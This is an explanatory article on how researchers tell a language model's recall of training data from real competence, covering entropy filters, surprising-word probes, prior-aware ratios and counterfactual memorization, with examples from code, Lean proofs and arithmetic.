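# How evaluations tell recall from competence when the right answer is predictable

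## Why does a correct answer not show whether a model remembered it or worked it out?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers fit it to a very large body of existing writing, called its training data, and people use it to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Researchers usually measure how well a model does such work by counting its correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. The count is hard to interpret when some of the items, or near copies of them, were in the training data. A correct answer may then come from recall, meaning the model produces it because the item was in its training data, or from competence, meaning the model uses a method that also produces correct answers to new items of that kind. People who cite a benchmark score mostly want to know how the model will do on new cases, such as the next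 bug or conjecture, and recall of old items doesn't help them predict that.

Recall and competence are unusually hard to tell apart in mathematics, programming and formal logic. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

### Prediction, probability and entropy

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a passage, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation.

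An evaluator who suspects recall typically cuts a known passage in two. The model receives the first part, the prefix, and the evaluator scores it on the second part, the target. The probability of the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it:

P(target | prefix) = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(tₖ | prefix, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

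The probability that a model produces a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, that product is about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it rises to about 60%. A model therefore reproduces a long passage regularly only when nearly every token is close to certain.

Entropy measures how uncertain a continuation is. For a single token, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p bits, summed over the possible tokens, where p is each token's probability. If four tokens could come next and all are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero. Lower entropy means the continuation is more predictable. But one model may be nearly certain of the answer to a hard sum while another is guessing, so an entropy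 figure means little unless we know which model or distribution it belongs to.

Training data ends at a cutoff date, so it cannot contain a text first written later, unless that text copies something older. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, call a text in the training data a member and any other text a non-member. They count near-duplicates as members because the model was trained on the content even if a few characters differ. Researchers call it contamination when test items or their solutions are members. This can happen by accident, because developers gather training text from the web, where benchmarks circulate, or on purpose, because a developer wants a higher place on a leaderboard. Contamination inflates scores and spoils comparisons between methods. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that if a model retrieves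 the answers, the experiment no longer measures the reasoning procedure under study.

### Three outputs that fit both explanations

A chat model asked to count from 1 to 1000 will very likely succeed, and its list will match text in its training data. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed calling a training text memorized when a prompt shorter than the text can elicit it. By that standard the list counts as heavily memorized, since a few words elicit a thousand numbers. They placed such prompts in a "gray area" and did not try to resolve them, because their concern was copyright in creative works. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue that even this gives too much credit to memorization, because a model can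 produce the list by simple reasoning without having trained on that exact request and reply. It surely can, but the list would be the same either way, so it doesn't show whether a given model reasoned or remembered on a given occasion.

The second example is the import statements that usually open Python files and load ready-made libraries. A data-analysis script that begins with `import numpy as np` very often continues with `import pandas as pd`. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) further trained six code models on 25 public software projects, then cut 100-token snippets of that material in half and had the models continue the first half. They counted a snippet as memorized if any of five attempts matched the second half exactly or nearly. Import statements were by far the most memorized of the kinds of code they distinguished, and simple, repetitive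 snippets in general scored higher than complex ones.

Catal and colleagues discarded snippets that the models could already complete before the further training. This removed the most widespread boilerplate, but not the habits of a particular project. Files in one project tend to open alike, so a model could learn the pattern from neighbouring files and complete a file's opening without remembering it. When the researchers repeated the training with a technique that limits how much any single snippet can affect the model, the import matches almost vanished. Less recall could explain that drop, but so could slower learning of general patterns, which the technique also causes.

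The third example comes from Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer checks. A statement to be proved is called a goal, and a tactic is a command that simplifies or proves the goal. One tactic, `omega`, handles what Lean's documentation calls "integer and natural linear arithmetic problems". For whole numbers x and y with x < y, the whole proof that x + 1 ≤ y can be the word `omega`. A model that writes this may match a proof in its training data character for character, but a student in the second week of a Lean course would write the same thing.

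Such goals are common enough that *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) defines a formal statement as trivial if any one of six standard tactics proves it within 10 seconds, or 30 for the slowest tactic. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) indicates how much a single command can prove. Each of six automated provers was given one call and 10 seconds per theorem on 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. At least one prover succeeded on 124,854 of them, or 64%. The provers search for a proof by fixed procedures and are not language models. They had help, since each received the facts that the original proof relied on, and in some cases an earlier theorem in the library already supplied an equivalent result.

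One example is a theorem about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The handwritten proof depends on a small trick, rewriting one expression as a product of three squares. The automated proof is the single word `vampire`, which calls a theorem prover. A model that wrote that word would give a correct proof without finding or remembering the trick, because the prover does the mathematics.

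### The two opposite errors

An evaluator who overlooks this can mistake predictable output for memorized output. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) warn that some sequences follow a template with "a single logical continuation", and that a model can reproduce such a sequence perfectly even if it never appeared in training. They found this more often in code than in prose. Tiwari and colleagues examined sequences from the training data of two model families, Llama and OPT, that earlier criteria would label as memorized, and concluded that 55% to 90% were consistent with the sequence simply being common. Their example is the prompt "The murder was committed by" with the continuation "John Doe". The phrase may well be in the training data, but "John Doe" is a likely guess anyway because it is a stock placeholder name.

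Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that earlier researchers had listed as memorized by a model called Pythia-1B and tested them on OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different dataset. OLMo-1B reproduced 52.39% of them with at least 90% accuracy. Many of the examples in the paper are sequences of dates or numbered variables, which anyone could continue. Others are a passage from the Book of Acts and the opening of a widely used software licence. Those texts are all over the internet and probably in both datasets, so both models may have memorized them. The 52% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of strings that a model could predict without having memorized them.

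Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, so they could tell more reliably which passages it had been trained on. On Wikipedia passages, the model reproduced ten-token endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were. Roughly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorization were therefore false positives.

The opposite error is to mistake memorized output for competence. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated a model, and its average score across six benchmarks rose 8.82 points above what clean training had achieved. Anyone who saw only the scores would attribute the increase to skill. Checking for copied text does not reliably prevent this error. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a function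 that limits how often a program may send requests. The tested model's version overlapped only partly with the original's wording, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 means identical phrasing, yet it matched the original's behaviour completely. A comparison model's version did not match the behaviour at all. This single case proves little, since the comparison model may just be worse at programming, but it shows how recalled code could pass a search for verbatim copies.

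### Why confidence does not settle the matter

For open-ended text, a model is often more certain of what it remembers, so the probabilities it assigns can help identify recall. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports near-zero entropy on training sequences when models had learned from only a small fraction of the available data, and treats this as the mark of memorization. A stranger's seven-digit telephone number is another example. Nothing in the person's name determines the number, so a model that has never seen it can do no better than one chance in ten million, a surprisal of about 23 bits. If the model gives the right number a probability of 0.9, it has seen the number before.

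An ideal solver asked for 17 × 24 gives 408 a probability near 1, so the entropy is near zero. A model that has only stored the line "17 × 24 = 408" does the same. There is therefore no measurable gap between calculating the answer and remembering it, unlike the 23-bit gap between guessing the telephone number and remembering it.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) offers a way to generalize this point. It follows models as they learn an artificial grammar and scores them in bits, where lower is better. A naive model scores 0, and a model with complete knowledge of the grammar scores −14.51. Knowing the rules cannot take a model below −14.51, so a model that scores lower on familiar strings must have learned which particular strings were in the training data. This is possible only because the grammar leaves some choices open. Where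 the rules fully determine the target, a model that knows them already gives it a probability of 1, and memorizing the target cannot improve its score.

Real models are not ideal solvers, so an evaluator can sometimes infer recall from uneven performance. If a model fails most three-digit multiplications but gives one correct product with high confidence, it more likely recalled that product than calculated it. This inference requires knowing how the model performs on comparable problems it has not seen, which the correct answer alone doesn't show.

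### Recall and competence in the same answer

A model can partly remember an answer and partly work it out. Ghosh and colleagues imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who each memorize a German paragraph. Both can recite it, but the German speaker relies less on memory, because they could have guessed many of the words from grammar and meaning.

Porto recounts the First Proof project, for which eleven mathematicians contributed unpublished problems to separate reasoning from literature search. In its second round, AI systems did better on problems that resembled a published result. In several cases they solved a problem by carrying over an existing proof line by line, including its notation, without citing it. They could have remembered the existing proof but not the solution to the new problem, so the proof still had to be adapted. Adaptation matters in software too. *E2E-SWE*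 (2026) asked AI agents to rebuild public programs from a specification. On 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, three Claude models produced code that overlapped with the original by more than half, but a large overlap was far from a guarantee that the program worked.

Recall is not in itself a fault. Nobody can deduce that Python's standard numerical library is called `numpy`; they have to have seen the name. In experiments with artificial languages, Ghosh and colleagues found that models had always memorized some training strings by the time they had learned the language best, and they conclude that some memorization is unavoidable. Recall makes an evaluation misleading when a score that depends partly on it is used to estimate performance on unseen problems.

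Researchers use three kinds of method to tell recall from competence. Filters remove or give less weight to text that a capable model would predict anyway. For example, SERSEM, a method described in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026), gives little weight to boilerplate code and more to comments and long variable names. Unexposed baselines show how a model does without memory of the item. They use either a model trained without the item (the difference between the two models' results is the item's counterfactual memorization) or similar texts from outside the training data. For altered variants, the evaluator changes a test item so that the remembered answer is wrong or the familiar cues are gone, then checks whether the model still gets it right.

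## How can predictable text be filtered out before memorization is measured?

To filter out predictable text, evaluators first score how uncertain each target is. They set a threshold and either discard the targets below it or give predictable tokens less weight. They then prompt the model with the prefixes and measure how much of the remaining text it reproduces.

Filtering can change a reported rate substantially. Suppose a model reproduces 100 of 1,000 targets, a rate of 10%. If 700 of the targets are boilerplate and account for 90 of the matches, removing them leaves 10 matches among 300 targets, or 3.3%.

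*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) first excludes matches shorter than 50 tokens, which can arise by chance, then code and boilerplate, then passages whose opening occurs ten or more times in the training data. When the model Comma wrote without a prompt, 29.2% of its outputs looked like code. Of the natural-language outputs, 10.7% still contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens, so code cannot explain all the copying.

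### Scoring how predictable a target is

Some measures of predictability can be computed from the target text alone. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, uses the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total, so ten copies of one word score 0.1 and ten different words score 1. The developers had planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data. Before testing whether the models could recite them, they used the ratio to exclude endings made of structured, repetitive text. Another measure is how much a compression program such as zlib shrinks the text, since repetitive text shrinks more.

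These scores take little compute, but they miss text that is predictable without being repetitive. For example, the sequence 17, 24, 31, 38, 45 never repeats a number, but anyone who notices that it rises by seven can supply the next one. To catch such cases, an evaluator needs a language model to estimate the target's probability given its prefix. The usual measure is surprisal, which is −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Entropy is the expected surprisal before the token is known.

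The language model used to filter out predictable text should not be the one under test. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) compared 10,000 memorized, 10,000 half-memorized and 10,000 unmemorized passages from the training data of the Pythia models. The models' entropy was lower on the memorized passages. On the half-memorized passages, it fell while the output matched the original and rose where the match ended. An evaluator who filtered by that entropy would remove the memorized passages first. For example, if a model had stored a stranger's telephone number, the number would be almost perfectly predictable to that model, and the filter would drop it even though it is a clear case of recall.

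An outside score avoids this problem, but filtering with it still removes some real memorization, because repetitive text is easier to memorize. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares the training examples that its models memorized most easily with 25,000 others picked at random. The easily memorized examples had significantly lower zlib entropy, and memorization cannot have lowered those scores because zlib has no training data.

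### Probes built on surprising words

An evaluator can test only the least predictable words in a passage instead of discarding predictable passages entirely. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, did this with commercial models that return text but no probabilities. They found the least predictable words using probabilities from BERT, an older model with only 110 million parameters. Ideally they would have used a model that had never seen the text. They could not guarantee that, so they chose a small one because small models memorize much less.

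One of their passages has characters who "sat perfectly still with our radar humming". Few readers would guess "radar", and BERT also gave it a low probability. The researchers blanked out only that word and asked the model under test to fill it in. They did this for each surprising word in turn, and counted a passage of fiction as memorized if the model got at least two right.

They also tried choosing words by counting how many alternatives BERT ranked above the true word. The two methods can give different results. If BERT gives one word a probability of 98% and the true word 1%, the true word has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, but it may still be the second most likely candidate, so a model allowed two guesses would probably get it.

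The fiction test used about 8,000 passages, roughly half from popular books and half from books published after the models' training data ended. About 82% of the passages that the probes flagged as memorized by GPT-4, a 2023 model, came from the popular books. The researchers also tried the ordinary method of supplying a passage's first 50 words and comparing the model's continuation with the original. That method was right 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. However, the probes missed many passages. With GPT-3.5, the probes chosen by probability flagged only 12% of the passages from popular books, although nobody knows how many of the passages from those books the model had memorized.

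A second experiment gives firmer evidence because the researchers controlled what the model had seen. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that came out after the original model's training data ended. The original model restored 17.0% of 448 surprising words, and the contaminated copy restored 89.5%. Because the original model had no opportunity to memorize these words, its 17.0% is a baseline for how often it could predict them. The researchers then removed every word that a third model, Mistral, could guess. On the remaining 258 words, the baseline fell to 6.6%, while the contaminated copy still restored 84.8%.

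On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, GPT-4 restored 22.9% of the surprising words, or 13.7% after a similar filter. Ravichander and colleagues read this as slight evidence of contamination. One restored word was the name of the acid in a question about what forms when an acid is added to zinc. Hydrochloric acid on zinc is a standard classroom experiment, so a model that has learned some chemistry could fill the blank without having been trained on the question. The researchers acknowledge that their reference models may lack knowledge that the tested model has. This would be a serious problem in mathematics, because BERT would probably rate 408 as surprising after "17 × 24 =", while any model that can multiply would restore it.

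### Irregular tokens in source code

Programming languages force many tokens, such as closing brackets, but nothing forces a programmer to misspell a variable or leave a complaint in a comment. SERSEM, the method mentioned earlier that plays down boilerplate code, relies on this difference. Dikici, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *SERSEM*, give each token a weight:

| Kind of token | Weight |
|---|---|
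| Brackets, operators, keywords | 0.1 |
| Ordinary names | 1 |
| Names of ten or more characters | 3 |
| Text strings, formatting errors | 5 |
| Comments, misspelt or foreign-language names, TODO notes | 10 |

For each token, the method measures how much higher the model scores the correct token than the rest of the vocabulary, then multiplies the result by that token's weight. In a stretch of code with twenty syntax tokens and one comment token, the comment token has 10 of the 12 units of weight, or 83%.

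The researchers tested SERSEM on 25,000 files in five programming languages, half of them from the training data of the model StarCoder2-3B. Given one file from the training data and one from outside it, SERSEM scored the training file higher 79% of the time. A standard method that treats all tokens alike did so 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

The weights may explain only part of SERSEM's results, because it also reads the model's internal activity, and Dikici and colleagues do not report how well the weights do alone. To read that activity, SERSEM uses small classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled files from inside and outside the training data. The outside files came from a different collection, known for code under restrictive licences, so the classifiers may have learned some differences between the collections. The results were weakest for Rust and Java, which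 the researchers attribute to stricter, more uniform syntax. Formal proofs leave even less room for personal habits, so weights like these would probably help little there.

### How closely entropy tracks memorization

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, report a correlation above 0.9 between entropy and a "memorization score". The name is misleading, because a higher score means less memorization. They gave a model 100 tokens of its training data and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. The score is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's output into the original. Zero means perfect reproduction, and 50 means essentially nothing matched.

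One filter excludes cases in which the prompt already contains at least half of the target's tokens in the same order. This is sensible because a model can copy text from its prompt without having memorized it in training. Cooper and colleagues found that a chat model asked to repeat a passage did so equally often whether or not the passage was in its training data.

For single passages, the correlation between entropy and score was only about 0.6. It rose when Huang and colleagues pooled all passages with the same score and calculated the entropy of the token frequencies in each pool, reaching 0.945 for the model OLMo-2 7B. Entropy was low in pools of passages that the model had reproduced accurately and high in pools of passages it had got wrong.

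That does not make entropy a measure of memorization. The researchers repeated the calculation with LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions appeared after OLMo-2's training data ended, and found a correlation of 0.965. The model could not have memorized those questions, so the correlation there can only mean that low-entropy text is easier to continue. In one example, the prompt ended with a table of mostly zeros, and the model came within two edits of the original by writing more zeros.

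The pooling also contributes to the relation. Accurate reproductions are rare, so their pools are small and contain few different tokens, which caps their entropy. When the researchers divided each pool's entropy by the maximum possible for its number of different tokens, the slope reversed, and the pools of accurate reproductions had slightly higher values than the rest. The original relation therefore reflects how many different tokens each pool contains, not how evenly they are distributed.

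The fitted line started at a lower entropy for LiveBench than for training data, 2.2 bits against 3.7. The researchers used this starting point to judge whether whole datasets had been in a model's training data, and were right in eight of ten cases. Both errors involved unseen datasets from the same kinds of source as the training data. The method cannot judge whether a single test item was in the training data.

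### Comparing a target's own prefix with random ones

Tiwari and colleagues' prior-aware test needs no second model. It starts from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a target given its prefix to the probability of the prefix given the target:

P(target | prefix) = P(prefix | target) × P(target) / P(prefix)

The left side can be high because P(target) is high, meaning that the target is common after all sorts of prefixes, as "John Doe" is. It can also be high because the target is closely tied to this particular prefix. Dividing both sides by P(target) isolates the second possibility:

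P(target | prefix) / P(target) = P(prefix | target) / P(prefix)

Tiwari and colleagues count a target as memorized only if P(target | prefix) exceeds one threshold and the ratio on the left exceeds another. They need the first condition because the ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. A target whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million has a ratio of a million, but the model will still almost never produce it.

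To estimate P(target), they average the target's probability after each of 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. Suppose a target has a probability of 0.9 after its own prefix. If the average after random prefixes is 0.45, the ratio is 2. The prefix has only doubled the probability of text the model was already likely to produce, so the target fails any demanding threshold. If the average is 0.00000001, the ratio is 90 million and the target passes.

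A ratio this large is only a rough estimate. The researchers prove that the error of the average shrinks as the number of random prefixes grows, and with 5,000 prefixes the standard error is at most about 0.007. That is precise enough to estimate an average of 0.45, but not one of 0.00000001. If one prefix in a million strongly suggests the target, a sample of 5,000 will miss all such prefixes 99.5% of the time, and the estimated average will be far too low.

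The threshold for the ratio is also partly a matter of judgement. The researchers set it separately for each model, at the average ratio for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They note that this does not guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

To validate the test, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose 50 prefix-target pairs whose targets were names, ranging from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. They then compared the ratio with counterfactual memorization, measured by retraining the model without each pair. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend the ratio for ranking sequences. Since all 50 targets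 were names in encyclopedia prose, the result is weak evidence about code or mathematics.

Between 55% and 90% of the apparently memorized Llama and OPT sequences failed this test. The 90% figure is for four-token names, many of them countries and politicians. About 40% failed even in a set of sequences that each occurred exactly once in the training data. The share that passed generally fell as models grew, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to larger models generalizing better from similar text.

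A sequence that fails the test may still be memorized. For example, a model could have stored a whole sentence that ends in "United States of America", and the test would reject it because the ending is common. The 55% to 90% is the share of sequences for which memorization is unproven, and it depends on the thresholds.

### Guessed and recalled text

Prashanth and colleagues sorted the sequences that Pythia models reproduce exactly into three groups. They called a sequence recited if it had at least six copies in the training data, reconstructed if it had fewer copies but followed a repeating or incrementing template, and recollected otherwise. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, AAAI 2026) does not use the number of copies. It classifies a sequence as guessed if it follows a template or if about half of the continuation repeats material from the prefix, and as recalled otherwise.

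To test which scheme better fits how the models work, they trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's class using only attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. They judged each scheme by its worst-recognized class, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Their scheme scored 89.0% and the older one 64.7%.

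The new scheme has fewer classes, counting unmemorized text as one, which makes the task easier. After a correction for this, it still scored 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best four-class scheme. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the number of copies. The old template rule alone, with everything else in one class, scored 87.7% before the correction.

The networks identified guessed sequences mainly from the model's early layers, where attention links repeated pieces of text, and recalled ones mainly from its last layers. This is reasonable evidence that Pythia models handle the two kinds of sequence differently, but weaker evidence that the models guessed the sequences labeled as guessed. The rule defines those sequences largely by repetition, which is easy to detect in attention weights, so the networks may mostly be detecting repetition.

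One of the guessed examples is a file from Kubernetes, a large open-source project, that lists software packages in nearly identical lines. The repetition makes almost everything in the next line predictable except the package name. The model may well have recalled the name, but the rule classifies the whole sequence as guessed. Blanking out only the name, as Ravichander and colleagues do with surprising words, would test memory better.

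### Targets that follow from their prefix

The prior-aware test has a serious weakness in structured domains. Prashanth and colleagues give the example "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". If an evaluator cuts this sequence before the last entry, a capable model might give that entry a probability of 0.9. After a random prefix, the entry is extremely unlikely. The ratio of the two probabilities is enormous, so the test counts the entry as memorized, although the model may only have counted. The same happens with 408 after "17 × 24 =". The ratio measures how strongly a target depends on its prefix, and that dependence can be just as strong when the target follows from a rule as when the model has stored a copy.

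Choosing the random prefixes more carefully solves part of the problem. The Lean command `omega` is rare after ordinary web text but common after goals about whole numbers. If an evaluator draws the random prefixes from such goals, the average will be much higher and the ratio low, and the evaluator will correctly discard the target. This doesn't work for the multiplication, because other multiplication problems have other answers, so 408 remains rare after them.

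Tiwari and colleagues' high-scoring examples include data records with recurring field names, as well as terms and conditions that appear word for word on many websites. A model has probably memorized the terms and conditions, but it could predict much of a data record from the entries before it. The test cannot distinguish these two cases.

A template detector would catch the numbered sequence, but the one Prashanth and colleagues built covers only repetition and counting, and they don't present it as complete. Their recollected sequences included code that followed looser patterns. A reference model that can multiply would catch 408 because it would assign the answer a high probability. But BERT-sized models can't do the multiplication, and models that can have usually trained on a great deal of text, possibly including the test item. The filter needs a reference model that is as skilled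 as the tested one and has not seen the item.

### What filtering removes from code and proofs

Even a perfect filter would discard much of what an evaluator of mathematical or programming skill wants to measure. Excluding the 64% of Lean library theorems that Bodingbauer and Kovács's provers solved with a single call would leave a set that is harder than average.

Software has the same problem within each file. SERSEM gives an operator such as `<` a weight of 0.1 and a TODO note a weight of 10. Those weights make sense for judging whether a file was in the training data, but they would be a poor measure of whether a model can program, because a program can fail if it has `<` where it needs `<=`.

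Filtering out predictable code also doesn't explain why a model can reproduce it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* found that a comparison model without the exposed model's extra training also reproduced many functions almost word for word. Only 0.5% of functions were reproduced this closely by the exposed model alone. The paper suggests that the comparison model may have memorized similar code from its own training data, or that the code may be boilerplate any good model could predict. An entropy filter would remove many of these functions without showing which explanation was right.

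An evaluator also cannot assume that the result holds for the text that the filter removed. A model that reproduces 3% of the unpredictable targets may have memorized a much larger share of the predictable ones, because low-entropy text is easier to memorize.

Filtering a proof or program is most useful when it isolates a real decision. In a proof by induction, for example, choosing what to apply induction to may be the only difficult step, and most of the steps after it are routine. If several choices would work and the model makes the same unusual one as the published proof, recall is a likely explanation. If only one choice works, a competent prover would make it too, so the match doesn't distinguish recall from competence.

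## What would the model produce if it had never trained on the item?

A filter has no reference model, but researchers can build one by training the same kind of model again without the item. If the new model still produces the target, the original did not need to have seen it. If the new model fails where the original succeeded, the original probably succeeded because it had seen the item.

Vitaly Feldman gave this comparison a formula in 2020, for models that sort examples into classes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to models that write text:

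mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′]

Here x is the item, S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, and A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well a model does on x, and E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The item's counterfactual memorization is the average performance on x of models whose data contained the item, minus the average performance of models whose data did not. Tiwari and colleagues checked their prior-aware test against this measure. Zhang and colleagues used per-token accuracy for M. At each position, they gave the model the true text so far and checked whether its most probable next token was right.

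The ordinary test, in which a model continues a prefix, does not subtract how well the model would have done without training on the passage. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that the test in effect assumes the model would have failed, which is reasonable only when the passage is long and complex.

Counterfactual memorization works on the multiplication example where the filters failed. A model that can multiply gives 408 after "17 × 24 =" whether or not that line was in its training data, so the difference is zero. This doesn't show how a model trained on the line got its answer, since it may have recalled 408 even though it could have multiplied. But that hardly matters for predicting how it will do on new multiplications, because models of the same kind get this one right without having seen it.

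### One pool of models for every item

Leaving out one item at a time would require new models for every item. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training a pool of models on random subsets of the data. Any given item is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same models can serve for all items. Suppose an evaluator trains four models, each on a random half of a dataset that includes a ten-digit phone number and a multiplication with a ten-digit product:

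| Model | Trained on the phone number? | Digits right | Trained on the multiplication? | Digits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 100% | yes | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | no | 100% |
| 3 | no | 10% | yes | 100% |
| 4 | no | 10% | no | 90% |

For the phone number, models 1 and 2 average 90% and models 3 and 4 average 10%, so its counterfactual memorization is 80 percentage points. For the multiplication, the evaluator regroups the same models. Models 1 and 3 average 100% and models 2 and 4 average 95%, a difference of 5 points. The evaluator could add columns to the table for a thousand more items without training more models.

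Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Each collection had about 2.1 million documents and each model trained on a random quarter of them, so about 100 models saw a typical document and about 300 did not. They needed this many models because random variation between two training runs is larger than the effect of one document. To find out how many were enough, they ranked the documents with separate groups of models and compared the rankings. Agreement was close to perfect at about 96 models per group, where it began to level off.

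The news models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in articles they had trained on and 31.1% in unseen ones, but the gap varied widely between articles. Training on an old report printed entirely in capitals raised accuracy on that report by 65 percentage points. The gain was 28 points for a story about a suspended Texas student, and about 4 points for each of two notices about stock options that followed the same template with different company names and prices.

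An item can have a low score because it is predictable or because it is too hard to learn. The hardest documents, such as badly formatted or foreign-language text, scored low because even the models that had trained on them could not learn them. An evaluator therefore needs to look at the average for models that trained on the item and the average for those that did not, as well as the difference. If no model in the pool can solve a mathematics problem, the problem's counterfactual memorization is zero, but the models have shown no competence either.

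### Copies left in the data

The stock option notices scored low partly because removing one notice leaves many similar ones in the data. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Zhang and colleagues wanted this, since they were looking for rare information rather than common phrases and templates.

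Duplicate copies of a test question are a serious problem for someone checking a benchmark. If fifty websites carry the question and the evaluator removes one copy, the "without" models still train on the others. They may then answer from memory too, in which case the difference between the "with" and "without" models will be close to zero even though every model is recalling the answer.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this error. The researchers fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on random halves of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. For 100 of the questions, the set included the original answer and four copies of it, each with one token replaced. Each of the five versions had a 50% chance of being in a given model's training data. A model that hadn't trained on the original had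 therefore still trained on two of the altered copies on average, and only one such model in 16 had trained on none.

Counterfactual memorization, measured here as how much training on a record reduced the model's prediction error, averaged 0.50 for records with near-duplicates and 1.41 for unique records. By this measure, the models memorized the duplicated answers about a third as much. But when the researchers asked the questions, the models' answers were much closer to the original wording for duplicated records (0.36) than for unique ones (0.07), on a scale where 1 means identical phrasing.

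Removing all the copies together solves the problem if the evaluator can find them. One possible way to look for them comes from Meeus and colleagues, who calculated how much each training record improved the prediction of every other record. For a unique record, its own copy in the training data had the most influence, about nine times as much as the runner-up. For a record with near-duplicates, that ratio was only 1.3, so a low ratio is a sign that something very similar is still in the data. Training items that pose the same task in different words are harder to find.

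### The best result without the item

Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization. They follow a model through repeated passes over its training data and record its loss on a string, which is the average surprisal of the string's tokens, so lower is better. They also train a second model without the string. Its loss on the missing string first falls, as it learns the general patterns of the language, and later rises, as it memorizes the particular strings it does have. The Ghosh and colleagues measure uses the lowest point of that curve:

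contextual memorization = (lowest loss without the string − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the string

If the result is negative, the string does not yet count as memorized. They calculate counterfactual memorization in the same way, except that they use the "without" model's loss at the same pass instead of its lowest loss. An invented example shows how the two can differ:

| Pass | Loss with the string | Loss without it | Counterfactual | Contextual |
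|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 17% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 60% | 50% |

At pass 2, the model that trained on the string has the lower loss, but the model that didn't will reach a loss of 0.8 by learning the language alone, so a loss of 1.0 doesn't prove memorization. At pass 4, the counterfactual score is higher partly because the model that didn't train on the string has got worse. That model's lowest loss can't exceed its loss at any particular pass, so the contextual score can't exceed the counterfactual score, and contextual memorization can't begin before counterfactual memorization.

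In the 400-model study, Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes, although accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five. Some of the difference they measured may therefore reflect the decline of the "without" models. The contextual measure would remove that part, but it may remove slightly too much, because the lowest point of a fluctuating curve is partly luck.

### Frequent strings and predictable strings

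Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on artificial languages, where they knew the exact probability of every string. They picked three strings of different frequency and trained Mistral-7B on each one along with other strings from the language. A simple reproduction measure counts a string as memorized once its loss drops below 0.2. By that measure, the model memorized the most frequent string at training pass 6, the middle one at pass 10 and the rarest at pass 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures both gave the reverse order, with the most frequent string memorized last.

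The researchers removed every copy of the string from the comparison data, so leftover copies cannot explain the reversal. A frequent string in these languages uses common grammar rules, which the model learns from other strings. The model can therefore predict the string well without having seen it, and the string counts as memorized only once training on it brings the loss very low. The order depends on the language, and the researchers found an exception to it.

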